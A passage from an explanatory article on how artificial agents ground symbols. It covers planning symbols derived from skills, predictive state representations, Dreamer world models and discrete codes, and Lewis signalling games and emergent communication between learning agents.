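If the charger could be up to 4 m away, the third step would fail. The plan would still work from many starting states, but the robot couldn't count on it. To guarantee success, every state the robot could be in after one skill must be in the start set of the next.

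#### Why these symbols are sufficient

The same check works for a plan of any length. Let Zᵢ be the set of states the robot might be in after the first i skills, so Z₀ is the set of possible starting states. The plan is feasible if and only if each Zᵢ lies inside the start set of skill i + 1. A planner therefore needs only symbols for the start sets and a way to compute the next Zᵢ. For skills like Face, which set some variables and leave the rest unchanged, that computation is the intersection in step 2.

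Konidaris and colleagues also call these symbols necessary, because any other correct test must give the same answer for every plan. In an earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) note, however, that a different test happens to give the right answers in some environments, for example if each skill sets a few bits that show which skills can run next. They argue that one can always construct another environment in which such a test fails.

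The symbols are sufficient only for the skills they are derived from. If the robot gets a new skill, such as plugging in a cable from at most 10 cm away, it needs a new symbol for that distance, because "less than 3 m" is too coarse. It needs no symbol for the colour of the wall, because the colour doesn't affect any of its skills. In the 2014 paper, the same robot in the same room needs symbols like "at the left wall" if its skills take it to the middle of each wall, and symbols like "in the lower left corner" if its skills follow the walls.

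Such symbols have a clear meaning for the agent, namely what it can do now and what will be true afterwards. But the theory assumes that the robot can observe its full low-level state, which the original small robot can't do. Its code 0100 may come from a charger or a door frame, so the robot can't tell from the code alone whether it can start a skill that requires a visible charger.

#### From exact sets to probabilities

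Konidaris and colleagues tested the method in a simulated playroom with a light switch, buttons, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The agent had 20 skills, and 33 continuous numbers described the room. When they worked out the start and end sets by hand, a program turned them into 20 symbols in about 0.4 seconds. A standard planner then found a plan for the hardest goal, making the monkey cry out, in under 3 milliseconds.

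They also let the agent learn the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples for each. The learned sets were close but not exact: the agent could press the green button at any light level above 0, but the learned test required a level above 0.44. Learned symbols therefore can't strictly guarantee that a plan will succeed. In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez replaced sets with probability distributions over states, so that a planner can compute how likely a plan is to succeed. If Face succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot can dock from 95% of the states it leads to, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

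The 2018 paper extends this to a real robot that learned its symbols from three-dimensional scans, map positions and joint angles. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, information the robot needed to pick up the bottle inside. Nobody had specified that open doors were important, but the designers had supplied the robot's skills, which determined the symbols it would learn.

### Learning the skills as well

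A robot can also build new skills from its symbols. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes an example in which a robot moves an apple between two boxes. The robot starts with five skills, such as moving its gripper above a box and grasping. When one skill always follows another, the robot combines the two into a single skill, "grab the apple", and derives a smaller set of symbols. Another round produces the skill "swap the apple", which needs only two symbols, one for each box the apple can be in.

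With the extra levels, the robot takes longer to solve a problem that it can solve only at the lowest level, because it first looks for a solution at the higher levels. Whether a hierarchy is worthwhile therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) combined the method with a system that discovers its own goals. Without a task reward, the system stores interesting events as goals and practises where the expected improvement in its overall competence is greatest. The main example is a robot with a row of six light bulbs. The first lights up whenever the robot touches it. Each of the next four lights up when touched only if the bulb before it is already on. Touching the sixth switches it on and all the others off.

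The learned tests in this example look like the conditions of a classifier system. The skill for the third bulb can start in any of the 32 states, out of 64, that match #1####, and it ends in a state that matches ##1###. A planner can work out that the robot has to touch the first and second bulbs beforehand. In XCS, # marks a bit that doesn't affect payoff, but here it marks a bulb that doesn't affect whether the skill can run or has succeeded.

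The kind of test also matters. Oddi and colleagues used decision trees, which are built to separate positive from negative examples with as few questions as possible. A tree can therefore produce a set much larger than the examples justify, or leave out a variable. The researchers proposed a method that keeps the sets closer to the recorded examples.

Symbols learned in one place may be useless in another. According to *Learning Portable Representations*, this is a major shortcoming of the framework, because the symbols are tied to the task the agent learned them in. For instance, if "at the door" is a set of map positions, the agent can't use it to recognise doors in another building.

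*Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps revising its symbols. It starts with basic movements and no symbols, then repeatedly discovers skills, explores with them, turns the data it collects into symbols and plans with those symbols. It uses the plans partly to reach rarely visited states, where it is more likely to find new skills.

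More recent work often uses vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text. In 2025, Ashay Athalye and colleagues, including Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, had such a model propose many possible symbols in words and judge from camera images which were true. A learning algorithm then selected a small subset that helped model the effects of the robot's skills in a few demonstrations. The robot could use these symbols to plan for new goals, including tasks longer than those demonstrated. Later that year, Ziyi Yang and colleagues, including Konidaris, introduced SkillWrapper, which also gets its symbols from a pretrained model but lets the robot collect its own data by trying its skills.

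Symbols described in words are easier to apply to new objects and places, and people can read them. They also bring back meanings from outside the robot, since the model learned its words from people. The robot's skills determine which proposed symbols are worth keeping, but the model classifies a symbol such as "the cup is upright" as true or false in a given image. If the model is wrong, the robot may attempt a skill that can't work.

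## Meaning learned from prediction

A code can also get its meaning from what the agent expects to happen next. Two codes differ in meaning if they lead the agent to expect different futures. The agent can learn these expectations from its own record of codes and movements, without labels or rewards.

The small robot could use prediction to tell its charger from the sunlit door frame, although both produce 0100. Suppose each turn shifts the image by one column. A charger bar that produces 0100 will produce 0110 after a left turn, but the door frame never will, because it is only one pixel wide. The robot can't predict from 0100 alone whether 0110 will follow, but it can if it also uses its previous code. If a left turn has just changed 1100 to 0100, the robot is looking at the bar and should expect 0110 after another left turn. If the change was from 1000 to 0100, it is looking at the door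 frame. As long as the door frame stands beside the charger, reward alone wouldn't teach the robot this difference, because turning left is the right response to both.

### States made of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) formalised this idea in *Predictive Representations of State*. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, t = a₁o₁…aₖoₖ, that the agent could try. The prediction p(t|h) is the probability that the agent will see o₁ to oₖ in that order if it takes actions a₁ to aₖ after history h. For the robot, "turn left, see 0110" is a test. The test's prediction is 1 after one history and 0 after another, although both histories end in the code 0100.

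Two histories lead to the same state if every possible test has the same prediction after both. There are infinitely many tests, but a few of them, q₁ to qₙ, often determine all the others. The predictions for these few tests form a predictive state representation. In the linear version, the prediction for any test t is a weighted sum,

p(t|h) = m₁(t) p(q₁|h) + … + mₙ(t) p(qₙ|h),

whose weights depend on the test but not on the history. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates its state with

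p(qᵢ|hao) = p(aoqᵢ|h) / p(ao|h),

where aoqᵢ is the test that starts with a and o and continues with qᵢ. The agent can compute both terms on the right from its current state.

Littman and colleagues describe a system with five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the agent one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if there is no room. "Reset" takes it to the far right. The agent sees 1 if it resets when it is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise.

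| Floats since the last reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing 1 on a reset now | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Chance of seeing 1 on a reset after one more float | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

An agent with a fixed-length memory can't predict this system exactly. If it remembers only its last four steps, it can't distinguish four floats from six, but the chance of seeing 1 is 0.375 after four and 0.3125 after six. The two predictions in the table are enough, because each column has a different pair of values. However, the rule for updating the pair is not linear. A linear version needs five tests, in which the agent resets after zero, one, two, three or four more floats. When the agent floats, each of the first four predictions takes the old value of the next, and the fifth becomes a weighted sum of all five old values.

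A hidden-state model would instead store a probability for each of the five positions. Littman and colleagues proved that a linear predictive representation never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, showed that predictions can also describe systems that no finite hidden-state model reproduces exactly. Nonlinear predictive representations can be much smaller than linear ones. One of their examples is a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only one bit, and can flip it or rotate the ring in either direction. A linear representation needs 2ᵏ tests and a nonlinear one k + 1, or 1,024 and 11 for ten bits.

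Littman and colleagues describe such states as grounded in data, because the agent can check a prediction by carrying out the test, while it can't directly check whether it is in "position 3". But this grounds the states only in observations. If the robot's observations are codes, a mirror-image room with left and right exchanged gives the same predictions. If rewards depend on something the observations don't show, predictions about observations alone may not support the best policy, so later versions also predict rewards.

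To learn a predictive state representation, an agent must find a sufficient set of tests and learn the weights for updating their predictions. James and Singh treat these as separate problems in *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset*.

### How Dreamer learns a predictive code

Neural world models learn a state without an explicit list of tests. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), this state must summarise more than the current observation, change in a way that helps predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions.

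DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, does this with a discrete code and a memory. It learned to play Atari games from grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. At each time step, the world model works as follows:

1. Memory: a network combines the previous memory, the previous code and the last action into a new memory h, a vector of continuous numbers.
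2. Code from the image: the encoder receives h and the current image. It outputs probabilities for 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the program samples one value per variable. The result is the code z.
3. Code from the past: another network receives only h and outputs its own probabilities for the same 32 variables, so it has to guess the code without seeing the image.
4. Readout: further networks use h and z to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the game continues.

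Each of the code's 32 variables takes one of 32 values, so it carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and the whole code carries at most 160 bits. When the variables are written as one-hot vectors, the code has 1,024 entries, of which 32 are 1. Sampling blocks gradients, so training copies them past the sampling step unchanged.

Training reduces the errors in the readout and also draws the two sets of probabilities together. Let q be the probabilities computed from the image and p those predicted from the past. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

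KL(q‖p) = Σ q(c) log₂ (q(c)/p(c)).

Suppose one variable shows whether the charger is in view. The robot sees a blank wall and turns left, but its memory doesn't record which side the charger was on. The best prediction is then 50% for "in view". If the charger appears, q is 1 for that value and the gap is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the memory had recorded the side, the robot could have predicted the charger with near certainty, and the gap would be almost 0. Training therefore pushes the memory to keep this information.

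The gap would also shrink if the code stopped showing whether the charger was in view, and a code that never changed would be perfectly predictable. The reconstruction error discourages this, because the decoder needs an informative code. DreamerV2 also adjusts the prediction four times as strongly as the code, a technique Hafner and colleagues call KL balancing. Without it, poor predictions early in training could distort the codes.

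DreamerV3, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has a similar structure but minimises

L = L_readout + max(1, KL(sg[q]‖p)) + 0.1 max(1, KL(q‖sg[p])),

where sg again marks a quantity that training treats as constant. The middle term improves the prediction, and the last term makes the code easier to predict. Both use natural logarithms and stop affecting the weights when the gap falls below 1, or about 1.44 bits, so training can then concentrate on the readout. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every set of probabilities. With 32 values, no value can then have a probability below 0.01/32, which limits the surprise from any single variable to about 11.6 bits.

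DreamerV2's policy learns almost entirely from imagined sequences of 15 steps, each starting from a state in its recorded experience. At each step, the policy picks an action, the memory updates, and the program samples the next code from the prediction instead of computing it from an image. One network predicts rewards and another estimates the return. During training, DreamerV2 imagined 468 billion states, about 10,000 for every real input. The policy's errors never change the codes, so the codes depend only on what the world model is trained to reconstruct and predict.

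Hafner and colleagues tested which parts of an earlier version of DreamerV2 mattered. The scores below are fractions of the human world record, capped at 1 and averaged over 55 games. The last column compares each altered agent with the full one.

| Change to the agent | Score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | |
| Gaussian variables instead of categories | 0.19 | 8 / 42 / 5 |
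| No KL balancing | 0.16 | 6 / 44 / 5 |
| Reward prediction doesn't shape the state | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Reconstruction doesn't shape the state | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The agent failed almost completely without reconstruction, while reward prediction made little difference. DreamerV3 also depended mainly on reconstruction. In a classifier system, by contrast, a code's meaning comes from reward. Replacing the categorical variables with Gaussian ones clearly hurt performance, though less than removing KL balancing.

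### What discreteness contributes

Hafner and colleagues don't know why categories worked better than Gaussian variables, but they offer several hypotheses. One is that categories can represent separate possibilities. If −1 stands for a charger on the left and 1 for a charger on the right, a single Gaussian fitted to both has its peak at 0, which corresponds to neither. A category variable can give each side a probability of 50%. Other hypotheses are that sparse codes generalise better, that gradients behave better during training, and that categories suit the sudden changes in Atari games, such as an enemy disappearing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because switching to Gaussian variables changes all of these properties at once.

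Meyer and colleagues came closer to separating them. They trained encoders and then world models on a million steps of random movement in small grid worlds. They then ran each world model many times for 30 steps and compared how often the simulated and real agents reached each state. All the encoders did equally well in an empty room. When there was a wall, agents simulated with continuous representations rarely got through the gap in it, and the difference between encoders was largest in a world with a key and a door. The difference disappeared when the world models were large enough.

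Meyer and colleagues found that one-hot vectors gave far better world models than the same encoder's codebook vectors. Both are equally discrete, so discreteness alone can't explain the advantage. The researchers attribute it to one-hot vectors being sparse and binary, but they did not test these two properties separately.

Their experiments on policy learning in changing worlds give a rough idea of how much sparseness contributes. In the world with a wall, a sparse continuous encoder improved on the ordinary continuous one by about two thirds as much as the discrete encoder did. The fraction was only about a third in the world with a key, where the average reward per layout was 866 for the ordinary encoder, 1,033 for the sparse one and 1,324 for the discrete one. These fractions are uncertain because the encoders also differed in other ways.

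In continuous control, Scannell and colleagues found evidence that rounding itself helps. Their agent's state has 512 parts, each rounded to one of 15 points on a fixed grid. That allows up to about 2,000 bits, against 160 for DreamerV2's code. There is no reconstruction, and the world model learns to predict the next code and the reward. They compared several versions on ten tasks with simulated bodies and ten with a robot arm:

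- With the same squared-error loss, the rounded state learned from less data than the continuous one.
- Predicting a probability for each code and sampling from these probabilities during training improved results further.
- A rounded state trained with the same kind of classification loss but without sampling did less well, so the extra gain seems to come from sampling.
- Sampling from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians sometimes helped a continuous state on the body tasks but did much worse on the arm tasks.

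The mixture result is important because a mixture of Gaussians can represent separate possibilities too. Being able to do so was evidently not enough.

They also tested different ways to write the codes. The world model kept its grid vectors, while the networks for reward, value and policy received one-hot vectors or indices instead. With one-hot vectors, the agent learned from equally little data on every task except making a simulated humanoid walk, but the vectors' size slowed training considerably. With indices, it often needed more data and struggled on the humanoid task. When the world model itself received either form, the agent failed to learn.

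This is nearly the reverse of the grid-world result, and the way the agent plans may help to explain why. The agent learns with discrete codes, but when choosing actions it uses the average of all possible next codes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one. This average usually isn't in the codebook. It still works, probably because an average of two joint angles is another joint angle, whereas an average of "has the key" and "has no key" describes no real situation.

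| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues, Atari | type of variable, sparseness, gradients | categories better on 42 of 55 games |
| Meyer and colleagues, same encoder | only how the codes are written | one-hot vectors much better |
| Meyer and colleagues, changing worlds | mainly sparseness, both continuous | sparse encoder better |
| Scannell and colleagues, same loss | mainly rounding | rounded state learns from less data |

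The results suggest that discreteness can help, but that its effect depends on the form of the code, the training method and the task.

### Strong systems with continuous states

TD-MPC2 learns a useful predictive state without discrete codes. It also predicts its own next state instead of reconstructing the observation, and it clearly outperforms DreamerV3 on continuous control. Scannell and colleagues' agent roughly matches TD-MPC2 across 80 tasks, but the two agents also explore and learn values differently. To isolate the effect of their discrete state, Scannell and colleagues added it to TD-MPC2 and found an improvement. The same change didn't help DreamerV3 on the harder tasks, and they attribute its weakness on those tasks to reconstruction.

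V-JEPA 2 also uses continuous vectors. Assran and colleagues trained an additional network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how these vectors change with a robot arm's movements. The system then planned by searching for movements whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. With this method, the arm could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The predictions made the vectors useful for planning without any reward.

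World models in 2026 use both continuous and discrete states. *World Models* (2026), a survey, states that most successful ones use continuous vectors, but it counts every Dreamer version as continuous, including those with categorical states. *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot arms, extends the categorical design to 64 variables with 32 possible values each, or at most 320 bits. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) learns bit strings for planning and search without reconstructing images. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, returned to continuous vectors and generates future ones by gradually removing noise. Each run can produce a different future, so a continuous state can also keep possible futures separate.

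Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, proposes another method, in which the agent carries several continuous states forward at once, so that one can represent "left" and another "right". Wong prefers continuous states because their gradients are smoother.

### What prediction leaves out

Reconstruction error depends more on large surfaces than on small objects, such as the warning light at the top of the staircase. DreamerV2 matched or beat earlier agents on most games but fell behind on *Video Pinball*, where the ball is a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction did little to train the code to represent the ball.

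The state can also fill up with irrelevant details. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports a test in which probes of a Dreamer-type model's state explained 81% of the variation in the distractors but only 46% of the variation in the task-relevant features. In most of the other tests, the probes explained more of the variation in the task features than in the distractors, and several showed almost no trace of the distractors, so reconstruction doesn't always cause this problem.

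*HarmonyDream* (2023) changes the balance between the losses by adjusting their weights during training, which improved DreamerV3 in *Minecraft*. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes reconstruction and has the model predict values and the agent's own past actions instead. But a model without reconstruction can ignore things that never change. For example, if walls are striped in some buildings and plain in others, an encoder trained only to predict the next code can leave out the stripes without making its predictions worse. This is a problem if the robot later needs to know which kind of building it is in.

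Adding a term that forces codes to vary can lead an encoder to represent the background instead of what moves in front of it. For example, striped walls that differ between buildings but stay the same within each make the codes both varied and easy to predict. In 2022 Vlad Sobal and colleagues found that encoders trained this way coped with background noise that changed at every step but failed when the noise stayed fixed, with the codes representing the background at the expense of the moving object.

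An agent can perform a task well even if its predictions are inaccurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three representative families of world models on simple control tasks in which the true motion was known. Some agents did well at the tasks although their world models described the motion poorly. Models that learned from images had particular trouble with speed, which a single frame doesn't show. Supplying the speed directly improved their predictions, but models given the full physical state still predicted better. The tests covered only simple environments without randomness, so they don't show how often agents perform well with inaccurate world models.

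Like reward, prediction can't separate two features that always occur together, such as a charger and the wall socket beside it, because both predict the same result for every test the robot can run. More recordings from the same buildings or a larger codebook wouldn't help. The robot would need an action that affects only one of them, such as pushing the charger away from the wall, or a building where one appears without the other.

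## Meaning shared between agents through signals

The small robot can't tell from the code 0000 whether its charger is just outside the left or right edge of the image. A second robot that can see the charger could help by switching on a red or blue light. At first the lights mean nothing to either robot, and no teacher explains them.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969 to study how signals could get a meaning without prior agreement. One round goes like this:

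1. Chance picks a state, here "charger left" or "charger right", each half of the time.
2. The sender sees the state and chooses a signal, red or blue.
3. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, turning left or right.
4. If the act suits the state, both robots earn a reward of 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

The sender has four fixed rules: red for left and blue for right, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The receiver also has four. Of the 16 combinations, two succeed every time, two fail every time and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. Both are equilibria, meaning neither robot can do better by changing only its own rule.

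Red means "left" in one signalling system and "right" in the other. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that swapping the signals in both agents' rules leaves every payoff the same. This is equivalent to shuffling the robot's codes, except that two agents now have to end up with the same shuffle. Nothing about a red light favours one meaning, so its meaning depends on which equilibrium the robots reach.

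### Four rounds by hand

Very simple learners can reach a signalling system. In the scheme that Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyse in *Learning to signal*, the sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one red and one blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one "left" and one "right" ball. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends its colour as the signal. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and takes the action it shows. Both put their ball back, and if the round was a success, each adds another of the same kind.

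The sender adds a red ball to its "right" urn exactly when the receiver adds a "right" ball to its red urn. Four numbers therefore describe both agents. Here is one possible start:

| Round | Charger | Light | Turn | Left–red | Left–blue | Right–red | Right–blue | Chance of success next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | right | red | right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |
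| 2 | left | red | right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | left | blue | left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | right | red | right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.59 |

After round 1, for example, if the charger is on the right, the sender picks red with probability 2/3 and the receiver then turns right with probability 2/3. Adding up all the ways to succeed gives

½ [(½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½) + (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½)] ≈ 0.51.

The robots learned nothing from their mistake in round 2. Even so, Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate approaches 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability ½. An early success with red and "left" would have made the other system more likely.

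Agents can be slow to learn to signal successfully. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran this game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still below 80% and reached a similar rate only later.

### Pooling

In a pooling equilibrium, several states share one signal, and neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. In total pooling, all states share the same signal, so it carries no information about the state.

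Suppose the charger is on the left 90% of the time. A receiver that always turns left succeeds in 90% of rounds without looking at the lights. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms uses these odds to show why evolving populations can get stuck. If senders choose their lights at random, a receiver that starts responding to them drops to 50%. A sender that starts signalling accurately also gains nothing, because nobody responds. When both sides are equally likely, the receiver succeeds 50% of the time either way, so responding to the lights doesn't lower its success, and pooling, where the lights carry no information, is unstable. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was a moral certainty, but took this back because of cases like these. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that pairs of urn learners can get stuck in the same way.

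With three states, three signals and three acts, pooling can occur even if all states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both states 1 and 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 or act 2 at random, and signals 2 and 3 with act 3. The pair succeeds in two thirds of rounds, compared with one third by guessing. Signal 2 would be more useful for state 2, but if only the sender makes that change, the receiver still responds with act 3 and both do worse.

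Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners could settle in such a pattern, since learners that are still improving slowly might look settled in simulations. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can, with positive probability. Learners can settle in any pattern where each group of connected states and signals contains only one state or only one signal. Here the groups are {states 1 and 2, signal 1} and {state 3, signals 2 and 3}.

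Barrett counted how often this happened, treating a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds:

| States, signals and acts | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Every run still did better than chance. In a smaller set of runs with three states, adding a fourth signal cut failures from 12% to 1.5%. Learning from mistakes also helped. With four states, removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%, because the agents could forget a bad convention. Removing two balls brought it down to 76%, because the punishment then also destroyed good conventions.

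### The Talking Heads experiment

Lewis's sender already has its categories, such as "charger left". In the Talking Heads experiment, which Luc Steels began in 1999, agents had to form the categories as well as the words. Pairs of cameras faced a board with coloured shapes, and software agents took turns controlling them. In each game, one agent was the speaker and another the hearer:

1. The speaker picks one shape on the board as the topic.
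2. In a discrimination game, it looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other shapes. A category is a range of some measurement, such as horizontal position or brightness. If no category works, the speaker can split a range in half to make finer ones.
3. In the naming part, it chooses the word with the highest score for that category, or invents one.
4. The hearer looks up the word in its own memory and points to the shape that fits.
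5. If the shape is right, both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken its competitors. If it is wrong, they weaken the link, and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then finds a category of its own for that shape and links the word to it.

Suppose three shapes have horizontal positions of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the topic is the first. An agent that divides positions only at 0.5 can't separate 0.1 from 0.4, so it splits the lower half at 0.25. "Below 0.25" then fits only the topic.

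When a speaker uses a new word for "far left" to name a shape that is also the darkest, the hearer may link the word to "dark". They will understand each other as long as the leftmost shape is also the darkest. When the leftmost and darkest shapes are different, they fail, and repeated failures shift the scores until both agents use the word for the same thing. Agents also keep categories that help them in these games and drop unused ones, so success makes their categories more alike as well as their words.

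Steels and Tony Belpaeme tested this second effect in colour simulations published in 2005. Agents that played only discrimination games all learned to tell colours apart, but each divided them up differently. When agents also had to name the colours to each other, their categories became much more alike.

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), Steels takes agents' growing success in a colour guessing game as the objective test of his claim. Rising success shows that the agents are coordinating, but the test can reveal a difference in meaning only if the scenes include cases where that difference affects the agents' choices. For example, two agents that never see a dark shape on the right could pass the test while attaching different meanings to the same signal.

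Critics disagreed about how much the games had solved. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi acknowledges progress but argues that the step from symbols that point to things to relations among symbols needs the most research. Harnad's zebra example requires this step, because the agent learns a new word from a description made of old ones. Taddeo and Floridi, whose condition bans built-in meanings, could also object that Steels's agents start with a way to point and a programmed response to success.

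### Sending a rule instead of a name

In the Talking Heads experiment, a word picks out an object that both agents can see. The preprint *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, September 2026) studies signals that have to convey a rule. One neural network, the speaker, sees two to four worked examples, each a small coloured grid before and after the same transformation. It then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, which allows 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ messages, about a trillion. A second network, the executor, never sees the examples. It receives the symbols and a new grid, and has to produce the transformed grid.

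The rules combine up to three of 30 operations, such as rotating the grid, swapping two colours or letting the coloured cells fall to one side. To test whether the networks could handle new combinations, Capone held back 300 sequences of three operations. But training also rotates, reflects and recolours the grids, which can turn one rule into another. A search found that only 100 of the 300 were really new. The scores below cover only these 100, and an output counts as correct only if every cell is right.

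The executor always learns from the correct output. The speaker learns in one of two ways. With reward training, it tries four messages per episode and makes those that led to better outputs more likely. With gradient training, the executor's error passes back through the symbols using straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, so the speaker also learns how its symbols should change.

| How the speaker learns to see the examples | Gradient | Reward |
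|---|---|---|
| Together with the code | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Copied from a trained system with continuous messages | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| Separately, from the examples alone | 19.1% | 15.8% |

In the last row, the speaker's visual part is first trained separately to give similar vectors to different examples of the same rule, without rule labels or answers, and is then frozen. A system that sends eight continuous vectors instead of symbols scored 19.2%. After this visual training, using discrete symbols therefore barely lowers the score under gradient training and lowers it by about three points under reward training. All these systems, including the continuous one, still fail on about four in five new rules, so something other than the symbols probably limits the best scores.

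Capone tested whether the messages carried the rule. When the executor received a message from another episode, the share of correct cells on held-out pairs of operations fell from 0.87 to 0.35 with the gradient code and from 0.81 to 0.36 with the reward code, and almost no grid was completely right. A new executor that learned from a frozen speaker's messages solved 15% of the new rules with the gradient code and 11 to 12% with the reward code. It solved only 0.4% when the messages were shuffled between episodes, so the code isn't private to the two networks that developed it.

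### Labels and regions

The reward-trained speaker was more consistent than the gradient-trained one, using its most common message for a given operation in 87% of episodes, compared with 56%. In one reward-trained run, one symbol marked nearly all recolourings, colour swaps and borders, another marked rotations and reflections, and a third marked the falling operations. A second symbol in the message helped distinguish the operations within each group.

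For a harder test, Capone used rules from ARC-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. After training on about 240 kinds of rule, a decoder tried to identify the rule from the message alone. It learned from half of the episodes and was scored on the other half:

| Decoder, 239 rules | Gradient code | Reward code | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for an identical message | 22% | 9% | 0.4% |
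| Looks for the message that differs in the fewest places | 42% | 9% | 0.4% |

The reward-trained speaker used only about 50 messages for 239 rules, so many rules shared a label, which is partial pooling on a larger scale. The gradient-trained speaker rarely repeated a message exactly, but its messages for one rule resembled each other, so a decoder that accepts near matches did almost twice as well. Each rule corresponded to a region of messages, much as neighbouring prototypes in a self-organising map represent similar inputs.

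Longer messages and a larger alphabet didn't help the reward code. The decoder still identified only 9 to 10% of rules with 16 symbols per message, and 4% and 8% in two runs with an alphabet of 128 symbols.

### One message for everything

The reward score of 15.8% depended on training the speaker first on single operations, then on pairs, then on sequences of three. When all of these were mixed together from the start, the score was 2.3%, and the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. This near-total pooling sustains itself because the executor learns to ignore an uninformative message, and then no other message increases the speaker's reward. It differs from codebook collapse, in which codes go unused within a single encoder. Gradient training scored between 18.4% and 19.3% in every order, because the speaker learns from the error signal what the executor needs.

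Capone found two remedies. The first is the staged order, which works because a constant message does clearly worse than an informative one when there are only 30 equally common operations. The second is an extra term in the speaker's loss, weighted at 0.1. Like the entropy term in lookup-free quantisation, it rewards messages that are predictable for each input but differ between inputs. Mixed training reached 15.0% with this term.

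More variety in the names was not enough on its own. Rewarding only the cells that a rule changes doubled the number of distinct names for the 30 operations, but half of the operations still shared one name and the score was 1.9%. Across 50 reward-trained runs, the score correlated strongly with how often a decoder could identify the new rule from the message (rank correlation 0.92). Missing information may not be the only problem, because in some runs the speaker's most likely messages were informative, but it kept choosing its symbols rather randomly and the runs scored only 6.5 to 9.1%.

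Capone compares the collapse with a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith, in which each participant learned an invented language from the previous participant's answers. Over ten generations, the number of words for 27 meanings fell from 27 to between two and five. Many more words survived when the experimenters removed those with several meanings before passing the language on. The parallel is suggestive, but the participants were memorising words and weren't rewarded for being understood.

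The preprint has one author, and the two main networks are small, with under four million parameters together. It's also unclear when the code will collapse. Under mixed training, it never collapsed with a second library of 17 other operations or with one random subset of the first library, but it did with the other subsets. Capone tried four explanations, including the number of operations and how easily they are confused, and none predicted when collapse occurred. The staged order doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. In a small pilot with two copies of a pretrained language model, the code collapsed in all four staged runs, while the extra loss term gave an informative code in seven of eight checkpoints.

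### What a successful signal stands for

The robots' success rate is an unreliable measure of the information in their signals. The receiver that always turns left is right 90% of the time with no information from the lights. Skyrms notes that a receiver that reliably does the wrong thing leaves the information intact. Red still identifies the side of the charger and predicts the turn, but the robots never succeed.

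*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) therefore distinguishes informational content, in line with Dretske's account, from functional content, in line with Millikan's. Informational content is how probable each state is, given the signal. After the four rounds above, red raises the probability of "charger right" from 0.5 to 0.69. Functional content consists of the states that make using the signal beneficial. It exists only at an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains, so the robots' lights don't have it yet.

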